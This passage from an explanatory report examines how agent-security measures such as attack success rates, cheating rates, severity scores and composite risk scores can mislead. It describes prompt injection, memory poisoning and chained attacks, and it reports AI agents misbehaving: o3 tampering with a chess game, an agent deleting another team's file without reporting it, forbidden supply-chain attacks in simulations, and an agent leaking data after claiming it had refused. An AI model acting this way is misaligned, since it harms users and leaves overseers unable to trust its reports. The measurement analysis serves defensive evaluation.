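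The flaw was in ordinary software, so a tester can check a fix by sending a false click and seeing whether the task starts. Someone with Anthropic's records could also measure the patch half-life and the share of users who had chosen the riskier setting. The demonstration doesn't show how many people had a malicious extension, whether anyone lost data, or how quickly Anthropic would have noticed an attack. If the logs don't distinguish false clicks from real ones, it may never be possible to count past attacks.

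Data on real incidents would fill some of these gaps, but incident counts can't be compared fairly without a denominator. Three incidents among 50 agents is a much higher rate than 12 among 5,000. The number of agents can be a poor denominator, because an assistant that reads ten outside emails a week is far less exposed than one that reads thousands. Incidents per million pieces of outside text would be a fairer measure, but only the operator has the data to calculate it.

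Undetected attacks distort the figures further. Suppose one company suffers 10 successful attacks and detects nine, while another suffers 30 and detects six. The second looks safer because its monitoring is worse, and better monitoring would make its record look worse. Companies can roughly correct for this by planting harmless test attacks. If a third company plants 40 and detects 30, its detection rate is about 75%. Six detected real attacks would then suggest about eight in total, as long as real attacks are as easy to notice as the tests. Attackers who try to hide will probably be harder to catch, so the true total may be higher.

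Companies also choose which incidents to make public, and researchers are more likely to publish attacks that work. A technique from Anthropic's ledger could limit this selection. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a *hash*, a code computed from the details that doesn't reveal them. Anyone can later use the hash to check that the details haven't changed, and Anthropic never removes a hash from the list. A company could do the same for each agent incident when it opens an investigation. Outsiders could then count the investigations and see how many the company never explained, but they couldn't count incidents that it failed to notice or left off the list.

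A vendor's survey can't make up for missing incident records. Suppose a company that sells security products invites 10,000 businesses to take part, 400 reply, and 200 of them report an attack on an AI agent. The true share among the 10,000 could be anywhere from 2%, if no business that ignored the survey had been attacked, to 98%, if all of them had. The vendor could still announce that half of businesses have been attacked, and it benefits from an alarming result. Businesses with a recent incident may be more willing to reply. Some may count attacks that their filters blocked, and others may not know that their agents leaked anything. Contacting a random sample of the businesses that didn't reply would narrow the range far more than sending another 10,000 invitations.

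## What goes wrong when measures from different domains are combined

Buyers and researchers often compare security figures for agents, and some add them up. Even comparing them is difficult. Shahriar and colleagues examined the measurements in 86 papers on threats to agents and found 124 benchmarks or datasets, 93 of which appeared in only one paper. Only four of the other 31 were built specifically for agent security.

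In 66 of the papers, the main result was an attack success rate (ASR) or a similar measure, but its meaning varied. One study of memory poisoning counted a success when a malicious record entered the agent's memory, whether or not the agent acted on it. Another counted a success if any of several rewritten prompts worked. The rate also depends on which stage of the attack is measured. AgentPoison, an attack on the material an agent retrieves, scored 81.2% for getting the agent to retrieve the poisoned text and 62.6% for the complete attack. WASP's rates for starting and finishing an attack differ by a factor of five.

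Two studies report the same average ASR, 84.30%. The ASB benchmark averaged over 13 models. The other study tested a single method of hijacking an agent's actions, using prompts that retrieve harmful knowledge without triggering the safety filter, and averaged over three areas of application. The studies counted different events, so the matching figures don't show that the attacks are equally dangerous.

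This means that choosing a defence takes a lot of work. If one paper reports that its defence cut the ASR from 40% to 5%, and another reports a fall from 60% to 10%, a developer can't tell which defence is better. Shahriar and colleagues conclude that they can be ranked only by running both again under the same conditions. Only 19 of the 66 papers reported utility under the same attack, so the developer often can't tell how the attack affected the agent's ordinary work.

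### Three separate questions

Security reports on agents often merge three questions that have different causes and remedies:

| Question | Source of the harm | Usual measure | Typical remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider hijack the agent? | Someone who controls text it reads | ASR | Better resistance, fewer permissions |
| Does the agent misbehave unprompted? | The model's own choices | Share of runs with misbehaviour | Different training, closer monitoring |
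| Is the surrounding software flawed? | Someone who can reach the flaw | List of flaws with severity scores | A patch |

Shahriar and colleagues merge the first two when they classify *reward hacking* as a kind of hijacking. In reward hacking, a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. In one of their examples, testers told OpenAI's o3 model to win against a strong chess engine. The model tampered with the game in 88% of runs, although nobody had suggested cheating. Since there were no planted instructions, a filter that detects them would not have helped.

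Software flaws are usually reported as counts, which can't be converted into success rates. Shahriar and colleagues describe an automated tool, AgentFuzz, that found 34 previously unknown flaws across 20 open-source agents. Another, AgentDoS, found 36 in 16 of the 20 agents it tested. These two counts aren't comparable with each other either, because AgentFuzz looked for ways to inject code and commands, and AgentDoS for ways to exhaust an agent's resources.

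A single incident can involve more than one of these problems. For example, no outsider directed the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, but they got out through ordinary software. This is a good reason to test for all three, but not a reason to average the results.

### What a cheating rate measures

In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. The tracker's reward hacking benchmark measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example in which testers asked an agent to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

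GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and Gemini 4 Neon had a rate of 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and the highest rate, 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These figures don't directly measure hijacking. In the file example, the user was honest and nobody had planted any text. A model that never cheats its user might still mistake a stranger's email for the user's instructions, and might then carry out the stranger's task just as conscientiously. Gray Swan tests indirect prompt injection in a separate benchmark.

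The rankings can also differ between tests. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places in the cheating test, but the most resistant model in PromptArmor's injection benchmark was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The two tests included partly different models, so this is only a rough comparison.

Cheating and vulnerability to injection may be indirectly connected, because a developer that trains its models carefully against one may also train them carefully against the other. InternetUA mentions research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) makes a similar claim in its headline. But both concern what a model does without an attacker, so a buyer who wants to know about hijacking still needs an injection test.

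Results from different tests of misbehaviour aren't on a single scale. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a test or does something the rules prohibit. AISI uses an automated monitor that may miss cases, so it treats its rates as lower bounds. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 cybersecurity tests, or 14.1%. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% comes from different tasks and definitions, so the gap between the two rates doesn't show a huge improvement.

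A third test was less favourable to OpenAI's recent models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra carried out forbidden attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards to see what it would attempt without them. GPT-6.2 Astra is a later model, so the results don't conflict, but a model that rarely misbehaves in one way may misbehave more often in another.

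Adding a cheating rate to a hijacking rate causes another problem, because an agent can cheat on any task but can be hijacked only when an outsider attacks it. Suppose an email assistant handles 10,000 tasks a month and reads 50 instructions planted by attackers. Model X cheats on 0.8% of the tasks and follows 2% of the planted instructions, while model Y cheats on 0.4% and follows 20%.

| | Sum of the two rates | Expected cheating | Expected hijackings | Total events |
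|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 2.8% | 80 | 1 | 81 |
| Model Y | 20.4% | 40 | 10 | 50 |

Model X looks better if the company adds the rates and worse if it adds the events. Neither total reflects that one stolen mailbox might do more damage than all the cheating.

### How a change of scale reverses a ranking

A *composite score* combines several measures into one number. Averaging an ASR with a severity score requires putting both on the same scale, and the choice of scale can determine which agent looks safer.

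Suppose attacks on agent A succeed 2% of the time and its worst flaw has a severity of 9 out of 10. Attacks on agent B succeed 20% of the time and its worst flaw has a severity of 5. If an ASR of 100% counts as 10 points, A gets 0.2 points for its ASR and B gets 2. The averages, where higher is worse, are

A: (0.2 + 9) / 2 = 4.6

B: (2 + 5) / 2 = 3.5

But an assessor might reasonably consider 20% terrible and give it the full 10 points. A then gets 1 point for its ASR and B gets 10:

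A: (1 + 9) / 2 = 5.0

B: (10 + 5) / 2 = 7.5

B now ranks as the more dangerous agent, although neither agent has changed. More generally, if an ASR of t per cent counts as 10 points, A scores (20/t + 9) / 2 and B scores (200/t + 5) / 2. A ranks as more dangerous when t is above 45, the two tie at 45, and B ranks as more dangerous below that. The ranking therefore depends on the assessor's choice of t, and no test of the agents can show which choice is right.

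Some assessors avoid the choice by giving 10 points to the highest ASR in the group. The order of two agents can then depend on a third that the buyer may have no interest in. With only A and B, the top of the scale is 20%, and B looks worse. If the assessors add an agent C with an ASR of 60%, A scores 4.7 and B scores 4.2, so A looks worse.

Changing the weights has the same effect. On the original scale, B becomes the worse agent once the ASR has more than about 69% of the total weight.

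### Ordinal scales

Multiplying the ASR by the severity seems to solve the problem, because rescaling the ASR then changes both results by the same factor. The products are 0.02 × 9 = 0.18 for A and 0.20 × 5 = 1.0 for B, so B is more than five times as dangerous.

This assumes that a severity of 9 is 1.8 times as bad as a severity of 5. But severity scores are close to an *ordinal scale*, where only the order of the values has a clear meaning. Finishing positions in a race are ordinal because they show who came first and second, but not how many seconds apart they were. CVSS scores similarly come from an expert ranking, even though they have decimal places.

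If each extra point of severity meant twice as much harm, A's worst flaw would be 16 times as harmful as B's. With the harm from B's flaw set to 1, the products would be 0.02 × 16 = 0.32 for A and 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 for B, so A would again be worse. Both versions keep the severity scores in the same order.

The ASR and the worst severity may also describe different attacks. Agent A's 2% might consist entirely of harmless emails, while the attack with a severity of 9 never worked. An assessor should therefore multiply each attack's success rate by its harm before adding the results.

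The calculation is sound if harm is measured in a real unit such as money. If a successful attack costs $500,000 on average for A and $20,000 for B, the expected loss per attempt is $10,000 for A and $4,000 for B. But most companies would have to guess the cost of a data theft, which brings in the same uncertainty as in annualised loss expectancy.

### A draft standard with 55 metrics

*Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen et al., 2026) proposes a common score for agents. Its four authors work at China Mobile and published it in July as an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft expires in January 2027.

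The draft has 55 metrics in four groups. They cover all three questions about agents and much else, including bias, legal compliance and how long a company keeps its logs. Each metric is the percentage of test cases that the agent passes. The assessor averages the metrics within each group and then averages the groups, with weights that can change to suit the agent and its use. An overall score of 80 or more counts as low risk, 60 to 80 as medium and below 60 as high.

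Han and colleagues tried the method on two agents. These are the results for Hermes:

| Group | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 28.57 | 23% |
| Interaction, including injection and jailbreaks | 7.41 | 25% |
| Operation, including isolation and shutdown | 96.67 | 25% |
| Basic security, including privacy and suppliers | 91.67 | 27% |
| Total | 57.3 | |

Hermes scored zero for resisting indirect injection, resisting jailbreaks and preventing tool hijacking. Its total is still only 2.7 points below the medium range because it did well on other measures. Changing the weights to 20%, 24%, 26% and 30% would raise the total to 60.1. The draft also requires an agent in the medium category to have no high-risk defects, which would probably keep Hermes out, but the total alone doesn't show this.

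The other agent, OpenClaw, scored 15.53. Hermes's total is almost four times as high, but Han and colleagues used 38 metrics for Hermes and only 16 for OpenClaw, with slightly different weights, so the ratio doesn't measure their relative security. OpenClaw did better on indirect injection, scoring 66.7 to Hermes's zero. That result would be more useful than the totals to a company mainly worried about hostile web pages, although the two tests may have differed in difficulty.

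OpenClaw's total also appears to contain an error. Han and colleagues score both metrics in its model group as zero but give the group 25 points. If the group scored zero, the total would be 9.8. They may have given partial credit because one of the two models they tried passed both tests.

Every individual score for both agents is 0, 66.7 or 100. Each metric may therefore be based on very few test cases, or 66.7 may stand for "partially pass". In the second case, the total is an average of ordinal grades, and its decimal places suggest more precision than the tests provide.

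### Counting one weakness several times

OpenClaw did not properly check or isolate the third-party add-ons, called skills, that users install. This weakness lowered its scores for plugin security, supply-chain control and sandbox isolation. OpenClaw also tended to pass on sensitive data after telling the user it had refused, which lowered its scores for both privacy and data transmission.

This is *double counting*. Fixing the missing checks on add-ons might raise several scores at once, while fixing an equally serious weakness that appears in only one metric would raise one. A developer who wanted a better total would have a reason to start with the weakness the assessor had counted most often.

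Separate metrics can still be useful. An add-on might pass a security review and later turn out to be malicious, leaving isolation as the only remaining protection. The assessor should report both protections but should not count two failed tests as independent weaknesses if they have the same cause.

### A score that includes capability

*AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026) rates 100 agents on how easily an attacker could compromise them, how much damage this would cause and how good their defences are. According to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, each agent receives a composite score and a place in one of four quadrants based on attack surface and defences.

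An agent's score can be inconsistent with its quadrant. An agent with a large attack surface and weak defences may score high, and a well-defended one may score low. This is because the score measures how well an agent combines power with protection, so limited capability lowers it even when the defences are adequate. For example, removing an email assistant's ability to send mail would make stealing data much harder, but could lower the assistant's score. The score might suit a buyer who wants a powerful agent, but it does not measure security alone.

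The three dimensions also overlap. An agent's ability to run tools is part of its attack surface, and Neelou and colleagues report that it explains 76% of the variation in potential damage. Public evidence supports only 17% of the credits the researchers gave for defences, so readers must take the defence scores partly on trust.

The separate ratings are more informative than a combined score. Neelou and colleagues found almost no correlation between a vendor's compliance certificates and its agent's defences, excluding monitoring. Adding the two together would have hidden this and let a vendor offset poor isolation with certificates. They also found that most confirmed incidents involved connectors, software packages and other parts of the supply chain, while most complete injection attacks came from laboratories and red teams. This suggests buyers should pay close attention to software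 flaws, although hijackings may be harder to notice.

### Combining the tests instead of the scores

Testing AI and software weaknesses together is useful because attackers can use one to reach the other. In *Bridging AI and Software Security*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) ran 3,250 attack scenarios on seven models. They compared two ways of connecting a model to tools: function calling, in which developers write the connections for a particular platform, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The attacks included prompt injections and conventional techniques such as malformed data and denial of service.

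The overall ASR was 73.5% for function calling and 62.59% for MCP. But function calling was weaker against attacks on the software, while MCP was weaker against attacks on the model. The overall rate therefore depends on how many attacks of each kind the researchers included. Suppose the rates were as follows:

| | Attacks on the model | Attacks on the software | Equal mix | 80% on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
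| Function calling | 60% | 85% | 72.5% | 65% |
| MCP | 75% | 50% | 62.5% | 70% |

With an equal mix, MCP looks safer. If four attacks in five target the model, function calling looks safer.

Gasmi and colleagues also tested chains in which each attack sets up the next. For example, an injection might cause a banking agent to stop checking its input, and malformed data might then authorise a large transfer. Chained attacks succeeded 91–96% of the time. Testing the model and the software separately would have missed this danger, even if the results were then averaged.

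The chained rate isn't directly comparable with the others, though. If a chain has four independent steps and succeeds 91% of the time, each step must succeed about 98% of the time, which is far above either overall rate. Either the early steps make the later ones much easier, or success means something different for a chain.

### Matching categories from different lists

Another approach is to sort findings into common categories. OWASP publishes lists of the main risks to AI applications, and the research organisation MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Many tools and reports map one to the other, but the categories don't match exactly.

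OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications classifies a jailbreak as a form of prompt injection, while ATLAS lists the two separately. If a red team finds 40 injections by third parties and 20 jailbreaks by users, it would report 60 prompt injections under OWASP's list. Anyone who wanted the separate counts would then have to reread the findings.

OWASP also lists excessive agency, meaning that a system has more permissions or independence than it needs. This is a design weakness, so it has no exact equivalent in a catalogue of attackers' techniques. An injection that exploits an unnecessary permission could count as both prompt injection and excessive agency. The category counts would then add up to more than 60 findings.

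The same label can refer to different tests. Han and colleagues measured "hallucination mitigation" for OpenClaw partly by whether the agent noticed that a file didn't match its description, but for Hermes they used injections disguised by encoding.

Category mappings still help red teams spot gaps, such as a lack of tests for memory poisoning. But one weak test is enough to mark a category as covered, so the number of categories covered is a poor measure of security.

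### The case for one score

Few boards or buyers have time to study dozens of measures for every agent before making a decision. Adversa AI suggests using its score to draw up shortlists and explain trade-offs to senior managers. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has a risk score meant to direct the most scrutiny to the agents that could do the most damage and to speed up approval of the rest. In its examples, the score ranges from 1 for a low-risk content helper to 48 for an agent that can change access policies in a live system.

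The best argument for a composite score is that anyone choosing between agents has to weigh the measures against each other. A manager who reads six measures and picks an agent has also combined them, but without writing down the weights. A published formula states the weights, so other people can check and dispute them.

This argument is convincing for sorting a long list, where a mistake means only that an agent gets too much or too little attention at first. It is less convincing for the final choice. Nobody needs a score to choose an agent that is better on every measure. If each agent is better on some measures, the weights may decide the result, so the buyer should see them.

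Anyone who publishes a composite score can test it by recalculating the ranking with other reasonable scales and weights. If one agent ranks above another every time, that order is fairly reliable. If the order changes, the measures aren't enough to tell which agent is safer.

### A profile of separate measures

The alternative to combining measures is a profile that reports each one with the conditions under which it was obtained. Shahriar and colleagues recommend that researchers state the denominator of each rate and what counted as success, report the rate for complete attacks alongside any rate for an earlier stage, and measure utility under the same attack. They also ask researchers to report how much computing and time attacks and defences take. Readers could then tell which results are comparable, although a fair ranking would still require common tests.

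NIST's work on agents is closer to this approach than to a single score. CAISI recommends reporting hijacking results for each task and over repeated attempts. In 2025, NIST also began adapting its catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. Auditors can use such a list to check whether controls are in place, but not how well they work.

A company can make a decision from a profile by setting a limit for each measure. This might be the result for an email assistant:

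| Measure | Conditions | Result | Company's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacking | 40 goals, 50 adaptive attempts at each, safeguards on | 1 goal reached | 2 goals |
| Unprompted misbehaviour | 1,000 ordinary tasks | 3 tasks | 5 tasks |
| Software flaws | Review of the harness and tools on 1 December | None rated High or Critical | None |
| Reach | Analysis of permissions | Can send private mail to any address | Approved addresses only |
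| Time to contain | Ten drills | 185 minutes at worst | 60 minutes |
| Utility | Same attacks as for hijacking | 90% of tasks | At least 85% |

The limits are judgements too, and a result just inside one may be partly luck. One goal in 40 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%. But a good result on one measure can't cancel a bad result on another. This assistant meets four of its six limits and fails on reach and time to contain. The company could address both failures without changing the model, by restricting outgoing mail and improving its alarms.
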